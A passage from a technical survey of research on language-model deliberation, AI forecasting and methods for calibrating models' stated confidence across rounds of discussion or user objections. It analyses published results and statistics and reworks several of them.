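A control in which each agent revised its answer alone also suggests that discussion mainly helps a group reach a decision, which is useful but different from showing the group which answer is right. In 12 repeated experiments, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than discussion when ties counted as wrong. When the researchers instead gave each tie the score expected from a random choice among the tied answers, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of discussion to 0.4 points against it.

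Corrections of wrong majorities are harder to explain with the urn model, in which agents only count answers. Real agents also read reasons, and it is easier to check a correct calculation than to defend a false one. If right answers come with more convincing reasons, an agent should move towards them on average, even when most of the group disagrees. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory and the original theorem leave out the influence of reasons. This effect may also explain why discussion helps more when the models are good enough to recognise a sound argument.

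Li and colleagues tracked answers rather than stated confidence, so their results don't show whether the models' confidence would have reflected which answers discussion had improved. In Collaborative Calibration, a method from 2024, several agents deliberate to set the confidence of a joint answer. Its developers report better calibration, but combining several agents' opinions could improve calibration even if the agents never exchanged them.

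*CRAwDAD* reports more striking corrections of confident mistakes. Replacing a wrong answer at 90% confidence with a right one at the same confidence improves the Brier score far more than a modest change in confidence could, but the reverse replacement worsens it by the same amount.

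## Forecasts revised after deliberation

When models forecast real events, reading each other's forecasts and reasons improves the group's forecast slightly at best. The larger gains that researchers report come mostly from dividing up the evidence before the exchange, or from averaging and correcting the forecasts afterward.

### Why forecasting is a good test

A forecast of a yes/no event consists of a single probability, which refers to the same claim before and after a revision.

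Events also settle a forecasting question after the model's training data ends. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) point out in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* that a model can do well on an ordinary test by having memorised the answers, whereas nobody knows the answer to a live forecasting question. EvolveCast, which compared models' revisions with those of human forecasters, did not use this advantage.

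Many studies save time by asking models to forecast events that happened after their training data ends but before the experiment. The outcome can then leak through the documents that researchers give the model, because search engines return some later material even with a date filter. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by having a separate model reject any document that hinted at the outcome, but it doesn't claim to have removed every leak.

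### How well models forecast without discussion

The best AI forecasting systems are now about level with expert human forecasters. In the summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935) and was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot.

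In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test. Several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, a caveat the institute also lists.

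Most of these systems search for news, and many combine several forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Averaging without revising

Averaging several forecasts improves the score even if nobody revises anything. If $J$ forecasters state probabilities $p_j$ with mean $\bar p$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

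$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac1J\sum_j(p_j-o)^2-\frac1J\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)^2 .$$

The mean of several forecasts has a lower, and so better, Brier score than the average of the forecasters' individual scores. The difference equals the variance of their forecasts. In one case from Li and colleagues' experiments, three agents forecast whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" on an episode of *Saturday Night Live*. They stated 68%, 72% and 22%, and she didn't say it. Their Brier scores average 0.343, but their mean forecast of 54% scores 0.292.

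If the three agents had all settled on 54% after talking, their individual scores would have improved to 0.292 on average, but the group's score would have been no better than the one from averaging their original forecasts. They actually revised to 28%, 24% and 23%. The mean of these revised forecasts, 25%, scores 0.063, so revising improved the group's score much more than averaging alone could.

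Averaging has limits too. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that the best single bot scored 4.5 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten top bots scored about 2 points below. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, the team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals.

### One round among three models

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested one round of deliberation on 202 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The models worked in groups of three and first made independent forecasts. Each model then read the other two models' forecasts and reasons and could revise its own forecast, but was instructed not to feel obliged to change it. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of these models.

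The researchers also varied the information each model received. For each question, they had Gemini condense comments from Metaculus into three packages of facts. For a question about US jobless claims, one package covered recent claims, another the wider labour market and the third differences between states. Either each of the three models received a different package, or every model received all three packages.

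The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast.

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Only the improvement for different models with shared information was statistically significant. It is small, equivalent to raising the probability assigned to what actually happened from 60.6% to 61.8% on every question. The researchers did not correct for running four tests. The usual correction multiplies the p-value by four, to 0.068, so even this result could be chance. The Brier scores show the same pattern, with a corrected p-value of 0.056.

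The copies also got a second attempt but did no better after the exchange, so a second attempt alone probably doesn't explain why the different models improved. Much of the copies' decline came from Gemini, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 in both versions, but with only 68 questions per version, this could easily be chance. The paper reports 606 observations for the copies in one place and 202 in another. Its test statistics fit 202. With 606, the decline with shared information would have been significant.

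The baseline is the median of the independent forecasts, so the usual benefit of combining three forecasts can't explain the improvement. But averaging could still contribute, because a median ignores how far away the other two forecasts are. Suppose three models state 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 20% and the mean is 30%. If each model moves halfway towards the mean, the forecasts become 20%, 25% and 45%, and the median rises to 25%. The exchange has shifted the group's forecast towards the mean without adding any information about the event. Comparing the revised forecasts with the mean of the original ones would show whether this accounts for the gain.

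The models were reasonably well calibrated before and after deliberation, and their calibration curves mostly overlapped. But with 202 questions spread over ten bins, a typical point near 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the curves couldn't show an improvement this small. Schneider and Schramm do not report AUROC or split the Brier score into its components, so it is unclear whether the models became better at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

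In all four versions, log loss varied more from question to question after the exchange. This would happen if the models moved their forecasts closer to 0% and 100%, which lowers the loss on questions they get right and raises it on those they get wrong.

The experiment also couldn't show whether deliberation helps by pooling information, because the extra information had no detectable effect on the independent forecasts. Giving the three different models all the packages instead of none lowered log loss by 0.038, with a standard error of 0.039, so the true effect could be zero or an improvement several times larger than that of deliberation. The researchers suggest that condensing the comments may have removed useful detail or made the models overconfident.

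Discussion between different models does not always help either. *Debate or Vote* suggests that discussion adds little beyond voting, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found that it reduced accuracy in a related task, in which several models had to decide how prediction-market questions had turned out. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time, and the best single model 82.4%, but accuracy after deliberation was only about 76%. The paper attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading those that were right.

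### Dividing the evidence

Li and colleagues argue that agents that have all read the same documents have little new information to share, so their system, InfoDelphi, gives each agent some evidence that the others haven't seen. It is named after the Delphi method, in which human experts revise their forecasts over several rounds of structured feedback.

Suppose a question comes with 18 documents. A keyword-matching formula ranks them by relevance, and all three agents receive the top nine. The system deals out the other nine, three to each agent, so every agent reads 12. Each agent then states a probability and gives reasons, citing the documents it relied on.

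In the second round, each agent sees the others' reasons and the full text of every document they cited, but not their probabilities. The prompt includes an instruction not to converge for the sake of agreement. The system then averages the three revised probabilities and moves the average towards 30%. An average above 30% moves half of the way, so 70% becomes 50%, and an average below 30% moves a fifth of the way, so 10% becomes 14%.

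InfoDelphi with GPT-5.4 mini had a Brier score of 0.1575 on 250 questions from Polymarket and 0.2006 on 231 from another collection, FutureX. The best of nine other methods on both sets was a debate in which three agents read all the documents and exchanged probabilities as well as reasons. InfoDelphi's scores were 13.2% and 17.6% better.

None of the nine methods was a strong baseline. On the Polymarket questions, where 23.2% of the events happened, stating 23.2% every time would give a Brier score of 0.178. The debate scored 0.1815, which is slightly worse. Its AUROC was 0.711, so it tended to give higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't, but many of its probabilities were too high.

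### How much comes from revision?

Most of InfoDelphi's lead over the debate disappears when both receive the same final correction. The debate's Brier score then improves to 0.1650 on the Polymarket questions and 0.2064 on FutureX. InfoDelphi's lead shrinks to 4.5% and 2.8%, and neither difference is statistically significant. On FutureX, the corrected debate also scores better than uncorrected InfoDelphi, which scores 0.2212.

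This correction changes calibration but not AUROC. The researchers chose its settings using the Polymarket outcomes, so the FutureX result is the better test. The correction also suits question sets that mostly resolve to "no", as both of these do. The 30% would have to change for a set in which most events happen.

These results for the Polymarket questions separate the exchange from the division of evidence.

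| Documents | What agents exchange | Brier | Brier after correction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents read everything | Probabilities and reasons | 0.1815 | 0.1650 | 0.711 |
| Divided | Nothing | 0.1698 | 0.1596 | 0.744 |
| Divided | Probabilities only | 0.1687 | 0.1585 | 0.751 |
| Divided | Reasons and cited documents | 0.1647 | 0.1575 | 0.757 |

With divided evidence, exchanging reasons lowered the Brier score by 3%, from 0.1698 to 0.1647. After the correction, revision improved the score by only 1.3%. AUROC rose from 0.744 to 0.757, which suggests slightly better discrimination, but the difference in Brier score is not statistically significant. Most of the advantage over the debate existed before the agents exchanged anything.

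Li and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from dividing the evidence, but one of their controls supports this only on FutureX. In that control, all agents read all the evidence and exchanged reasons without probabilities. Its Brier score on the Polymarket questions was 0.1649, practically the same as with divided evidence, so hiding the probabilities was enough there. On FutureX, it scored 0.2426, significantly worse than InfoDelphi's 0.2212 before correction, so dividing the evidence did matter on those questions.

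Seeing each other's probabilities may encourage agents to follow the group. In the debate with shared documents, disagreement between agents fell by about three quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated, so averaging their revised forecasts could improve the score very little. When the evidence was divided among the agents, they kept more of their disagreement, but their forecasts were just as extreme.

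### Why would reading less help?

The researchers offer a mathematical argument for dividing the evidence, but it doesn't quite fit their experiment. Suppose each document introduces an independent random error with variance $s^2$, and an agent's error is the average of the errors from the documents it reads. InfoDelphi's division then lowers the variance of the group's average error by 17% compared with three agents that all read the same 12 documents.

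In the experiment, however, the agents with shared evidence read all 18. Every document then has a weight of 1/18 in the group's average. Under InfoDelphi's division, a shared document has a weight of 1/12 and a private one 1/36, because only one of the three agents reads it. The variances are

$$\text{all read 18: } \frac{s^2}{18}\approx0.056\,s^2, \qquad \text{divided: } 9\left(\frac{s}{12}\right)^2+9\left(\frac{s}{36}\right)^2\approx0.069\,s^2 .$$

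Dividing the evidence raises the variance by 25%, so by this argument the initial forecasts should have been worse. The benefit must come from something the argument leaves out. One possibility is that when all the agents read the same documents, a vivid one influences every agent too much.

The *Saturday Night Live* question seems to illustrate this. Two agents relied on an interview in which Carpenter had used the word, while the third reasoned that a singer is unlikely to say any particular word in one broadcast. When all agents read everything, they converged on 68%. But the interview must have been among the shared documents, because two agents cited it in the first round and private documents go to only one agent. The third agent therefore had it too and interpreted it differently. Its other documents may have helped, or it may have reached a better judgment by chance.

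Another question was whether Starbucks would say "Comparable Sales" on an earnings call. The company's documents used "Comparable Store Sales", which didn't count. All three agents had missed this distinction before the exchange, and their average stayed at 94%. Dividing the evidence among them couldn't help because every part of it led to the same misreading. The final correction lowered the average to 62%, but the correct answer was no.

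### Models shown human forecasts

In an earlier experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd on questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human forecasters, and asked the models to update their own forecasts. Seeing the human median improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging each model's original forecast with the human median improved it more, so the models had given the median the wrong weight.

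The same study also combined forecasts from twelve models without showing them anything from the human crowd. The combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the crowd's on 31 questions, a small sample. The models' average probability was well above 50%, although only about half of the events happened. The correction in InfoDelphi addresses a similar tendency to overestimate the probability of "yes".

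A model can also improve its score by copying a forecast it has been shown. ForecastBench gives some models the current forecast from a prediction market. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and typically differed from them by half a percentage point. Its score on these questions mostly measured how accurate the market was. If a researcher had asked for a forecast before and after showing the model the market's forecast, the revision would have looked like a large improvement in both calibration and discrimination.

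Copying the market's forecast also discards any information the model has that the market price doesn't reflect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the market on heavily traded questions, but the combination of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone.

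## Ways to correct stated probabilities across rounds

Rescaling can remove overconfidence from a model's stated probabilities, but it can't identify which answers are wrong. Training can do this to some extent if the training examples include enough low probabilities. Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on single answers or forecasts. The main method for conversations in which a user objects replaces the stated probability with a reading of the model's internal activity.

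### Rescaling after the fact

Platt scaling replaces each stated probability $p$ with a new one, $p'$, using the formula

$$\text{logit}(p') = a\,\text{logit}(p) + b ,$$

where $\text{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Researchers choose the $a$ and $b$ that give the best score on questions with known answers, then apply the formula to new questions.

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A stated 90% means odds of 9, so the new odds are 3 and the new probability is 75%. Similarly, 10% becomes 25%, while 50% does not change. When $b$ is fixed at zero, the method is called temperature scaling, and the temperature is $1/a$, which is 2 here.

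A negative $b$ suits a forecaster who overestimates the chance that events will happen, whereas an $a$ below 1 suits one whose probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1.1$, the formula divides all odds by three. It also turns 90% into 75%, but it lowers 50% to 25% and 10% to about 4%.

Scaling can correct a shift in the overall level of the stated probabilities. As long as $a$ is positive, it keeps the answers in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged.

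A stated 100% has infinite odds, so researchers have to cap it before correcting it. With $a = 0.5$, the corrected probability is 91% if the cap is 99%, and 97% if the cap is 99.9%. The choice of cap matters for models that state 100% on most questions.

A formula fitted in round 1 can also make calibration worse in round 3. Suppose $a = 0.5$ is correct for a model that states 90% on every answer and gets 75% right. After two rounds of objections, the model keeps its answers but states only 60% on each. The old formula lowers this to 55%, so the model goes from 15 points underconfident to 20. Fitting a separate formula for each round would solve this, but only for conversations with the same kind of objections. ConfMAD, which adjusts confidence before other agents see it, has the same problem whenever discussion changes how the agents use the confidence scale.

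### Training with a proper score

Steering and DINCO can improve discrimination as well as calibration, but steering needs access to the model's activations, and DINCO needs many extra queries for each answer. Training changes the number the model writes in a single reply.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models with a version of the Brier score. A model answers a question and is about to write its confidence. At that point its output layer gives each percentage $i$ a probability $w_i$. If $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

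$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(o-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose the output layer gives "90%" a probability of 0.7 and "50%" a probability of 0.3. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. If it is right, the loss is 0.082. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss over many answers.

The expected loss is a weighted average of the expected Brier scores of the individual percentages, so it is lowest when the model puts all the weight on the percentage closest to the true chance of being right, which has the best expected score. The method needs only one answer per question, marked right or wrong, unlike the training that Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3.

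The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, most of which require combining several facts. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other sets covering school maths, trivia, yes/no reasoning and common misconceptions. The table gives results before and after training, and the columns marked "other" show averages over those four sets.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other |
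|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

AUROC also rose on the other question sets, so the models learned more than just to lower every stated probability. But the correction to their overall confidence transferred only partly. Llama trained on school maths had an ECE of 0.231 on HotpotQA, far better than before training but much worse than the 0.041 it reached when trained on HotpotQA itself. Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on.

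The training also carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Llama trained on percentages had an AUROC of 0.651 when it had to state its confidence as high, medium or low, compared with 0.572 for the untrained model. A version of Llama trained to rate GPT-4o's answers was better calibrated about them than GPT-4o was, with an ECE of 0.097 compared with 0.164.

In the second round of one experiment, the models revised only the answers they had rated below 50% confidence. ConfTuner improved accuracy more than the other training methods did, so the confidence was useful for choosing what to revise. Li and colleagues did not test whether it stayed calibrated after someone else had argued with the model.

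### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

ConfTuner trains a model's confidence in answers it has already written. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the answer and the confidence together by reinforcement learning. The model tries many replies to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For stated confidence $c$, the reward is

$$R = o-(c-o)^2 .$$

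A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer never earns more than zero, so a model can't gain reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model states $q$, its expected reward is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

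*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested RLCR by training Qwen3-8B on maths problems. The table gives average results on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions. CalibSFT is the paper's own addition.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Brier, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other | Brier, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
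| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.311 | 0.515 | 0.642 | 0.503 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) more than halved expected calibration error (ECE) on maths and also improved discrimination. It helped less on other subjects. The model answered 44% of those questions correctly, so stating 44% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.246, better than RLCR's 0.311. Training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration on those subjects worse than it was before training.

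### Training needs examples of low confidence

The same paper explains why RLCR doesn't work better. Reinforcement learning can reward only the replies a model produces, and Qwen3 rarely states a low number. If it states 40% once in a thousand attempts, each round of training pushes it towards 40% about a thousandth as strongly as if it stated 40% every time. The model therefore keeps stating one of a few high numbers. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

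The paper also reports that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training, which is hard to reconcile with its test results, where AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.824. The shortage of low numbers seems to limit improvement from RLCR but doesn't prevent it.

CalibSFT trains the model on target confidences before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 answers to each question and sets each answer's target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, so the targets still average 60%. Because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0% or 100%, CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns the confidence from wrong answers, but not the reasoning.

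On subjects other than maths, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had learned to state lower probabilities without learning which of its answers were more likely to be wrong. Applying CalibSFT before RLCR and four similar methods improved both ECE and AUROC in every case.

An experiment on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also failed because its training data had too few low targets. The researcher sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following a preregistered plan, the researcher then kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Nearly all of those had a target of 95%, so the model learned to state 95% whatever the question. Its AUROC fell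 from 0.554 to 0.509, which met the plan's criterion for stopping.

The researcher then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not planned. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model now stated 95% on about half the answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% on almost all the others, of which 22% were right. Platt scaling with $a = 0.41$ would correct these probabilities well, turning 95% into 77% and 5% into 23%. Rescaling can't improve discrimination, as training did here.

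The result needs replication. Accuracy on trivia also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. It had fallen just as far in the first attempt, which left out wrong answers, so training on them may not explain the drop.

All of these methods use outcomes or success rates as targets, so they train a model in how confident to be, but not in how much to change its confidence. Bayesian teaching, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model to reproduce an ideal Bayesian reasoner's answers as evidence arrives. In the earlier example of Venice and Toronto, the target after the source disagrees would be 37%, whichever city is further north. The method requires tasks for which someone can calculate the correct update. Nobody can do this for an ordinary objection, because the user's reliability is unknown.

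### Calibration under pressure from a user

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed measuring ECE separately at every turn, also trained a correction for conversations. In their experiment, a model answers a question and then receives a message chosen at random, such as "Are you certain about that?" or "That doesn't sound right to me." More messages follow until it changes its answer or the conversation reaches five turns.

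Zhang and colleagues developed MTCal, a small neural network that computes a confidence from the language model's activations. It leaves the language model and its stated probabilities unchanged. To set the training targets, they group the answers at each turn by token probability and calculate the share of right answers in each group. For example, if answers with a token probability of 80% to 90% are right 82% of the time at the first turn but only 60% at the second, the targets for those answers are 82% and 60%.

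The table averages the published results over three small models and three question sets.

| Measure of confidence | ECE, first answer | ECE, after one message | Brier, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 29.5% | 40.3% | 0.308 |
| Token probability | 17.3% | 28.1% | 0.253 |
| Token probability with Platt scaling | 16.1% | 22.6% | 0.233 |
| Network trained on all turns pooled | 8.5% | 15.2% | 0.207 |
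| MTCal | 5.8% | 4.5% | 0.194 |

Platt scaling left a larger error at the second turn than at the first for all three models on all three question sets. The two networks in the last two rows differ only in whether their targets combine all turns or are separate for each turn. Separate targets cut the error after a message by more than two thirds.

The Brier score improved much less, from 0.207 to 0.194, so the separate targets mostly corrected the level of confidence. This is expected, because the method gives right and wrong answers in the same group the same target. Zhang and colleagues do not report AUROC. MTCal transfers well, and a network trained only on trivia was almost as well calibrated on science and search-engine questions.

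The messages objected to right and wrong answers alike, so MTCal learned to estimate the probability that an answer is correct after an objection that carries no information about its correctness. If a knowledgeable user objected mostly to wrong answers, MTCal's probabilities for the disputed answers would be too high.

Another result in the paper suggests a much simpler correction, which is to calculate the token probability of each new answer from the original question alone, without the conversation. On trivia questions, the ECE of Llama's token probabilities rose from 6.4% to 26.4% after one message when the conversation was included. Without it, ECE rose only from 7.6% to 8.1%, and it stayed below 10% through the fifth turn. Qwen2.5-7B was still overconfident without the conversation, but its ECE stayed at about 24% instead of rising to 33%.

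Much of the damage to calibration therefore seems to come from the conversation itself, which makes the model's current answer look more probable. A researcher could try the same approach with stated probabilities by asking the model in a fresh conversation how probable the new answer is. This would also discard any evidence in the user's argument, so it is better suited to users who push back without giving evidence than to those who make an informed objection.

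A method called ConfChat also uses MTCal's confidence estimates to guide the model's answers. At each step, it scores five possible next tokens by combining token probability with MTCal's confidence, then adds the scores from the model's first answer. This raised accuracy by 1.3% at the first turn and kept it fairly stable under pressure. But none of the messages applying that pressure contained evidence, and favouring the first answer could also keep a model from changing its answer in response to a good argument.

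### Keeping a written record of the forecast

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and change how it records and combines evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster on 400 forecasting questions. At each step, the model searches the web or looks up data, then rewrites a short record of its probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It submits a forecast after at most ten steps. The system combines the forecasts from five runs and can then apply Platt scaling.

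Murphy ran the same system without the written record to isolate the record's effect. The table shows the published scores converted back to Brier scores. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites, and the model receives the current crowd forecast. "Data" questions are about things such as whether a share price will rise, and have no crowd forecast.

| Model | Market, no record | Market, with record | Data, no record | Data, with record |
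|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.149 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.145 | 0.146 |

The record helped both Gemini models, almost entirely on market questions, and did not help GPT-5.4. It may have kept the Gemini models from drifting away from a good crowd forecast. Copying the crowd forecast in the prompt would have scored about 0.034, which is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without the record. With the record, the standard deviation between its runs on market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030. Murphy suggests that the record either has a modest stabilising effect or leads to better searches, but could not test which.

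In an earlier conference abstract, Murphy credited all three parts of the system (the record, the averaging and the Platt scaling), based on tests with five models. In the later version, averaging more runs still improved the forecasts, but Platt scaling had no clear overall benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Murphy also dropped a large gain for Kimi K2.5, because without the record it had submitted forecasts on only 6.2% of market questions. Missing forecasts had counted as 50%, so much of the apparent gain came from submitting more forecasts.

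Keeping the whole history may be unnecessary. In a smaller test, a version that kept only the latest record and search result scored slightly better than one that kept everything, though the difference could be due to chance. If the same holds for arguments, a model could restate its probability from a summary instead of rereading every speech.

### Applying Bayes' rule outside the model

The "Bayesian" in the system's name is loose, because the language model chooses each new probability itself. Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical it would be if it weren't. The system added 0.5 to each rating and used the ratio of the two sums as the likelihood ratio. Ratings of 8 and 4, for example, give 8.5/4.5, or about 1.9, which moves a forecast from 50%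 to 65%. To allow for overlapping evidence, the system weakened every update by raising the ratio to a power. With a power of 0.35, the same ratings move the forecast only to about 56%.

On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the language model's own updates on the same evidence and 0.136 for ignoring the evidence. The method did worse than the model's own updates even though Murphy chose the formula's power using the same 80 questions, which gave it an advantage.

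Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, had more success with a similar idea. Their system works in four steps:

1. It sets a starting probability from historical data or, if there are none, by asking the model without showing it any evidence.
2. It shows the model one item of evidence at a time, and the model rates how strongly that item supports each possible outcome. The system can repeat this and reduce the weight of items on which the ratings disagree.
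3. It groups items that come from the same source and keeps one from each group.
4. It converts the ratings to likelihoods and combines them with the starting probability by Bayes' rule.

The table shows the results of removing each component on part of the benchmark, compared with a model that reads all the evidence in one prompt.

| Method | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
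| All evidence in one prompt, with LEAP's starting probability | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| LEAP without the starting probability | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated ratings | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The starting probability matters most, since without it LEAP does worse than the single prompt. But giving the single prompt the same starting probability removes less than a third of the difference in Brier score between it and LEAP, so weighing the items separately also helps. Grouping by source matters more for ECE than for the Brier score, as expected if double counting mainly makes forecasts too extreme.

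The improvement is less consistent across the whole benchmark. LEAP had a better Brier score with three of the five models and a slightly worse one with the other two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

LEAP would suit a debate because the verdict could not depend on who spoke first, and a debater could not gain by repeating a point. However, Chen and colleagues tested LEAP on collected documents, and arguments are harder to weigh in isolation because a rebuttal makes little sense without the claim it answers.

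This may also help explain why Murphy's formula did so badly. When the model rated each search result without seeing any earlier evidence, its forecasts were hardly better than forecasts that ignored the evidence. They improved when it was also given a summary of what it had already found. Murphy's formula also requires an estimate of how typical a long page of search results would be if the event happened, which is hard for anyone to judge, whereas LEAP requires a judgment of which outcome a piece of evidence supports, which is much closer to how people normally discuss evidence.
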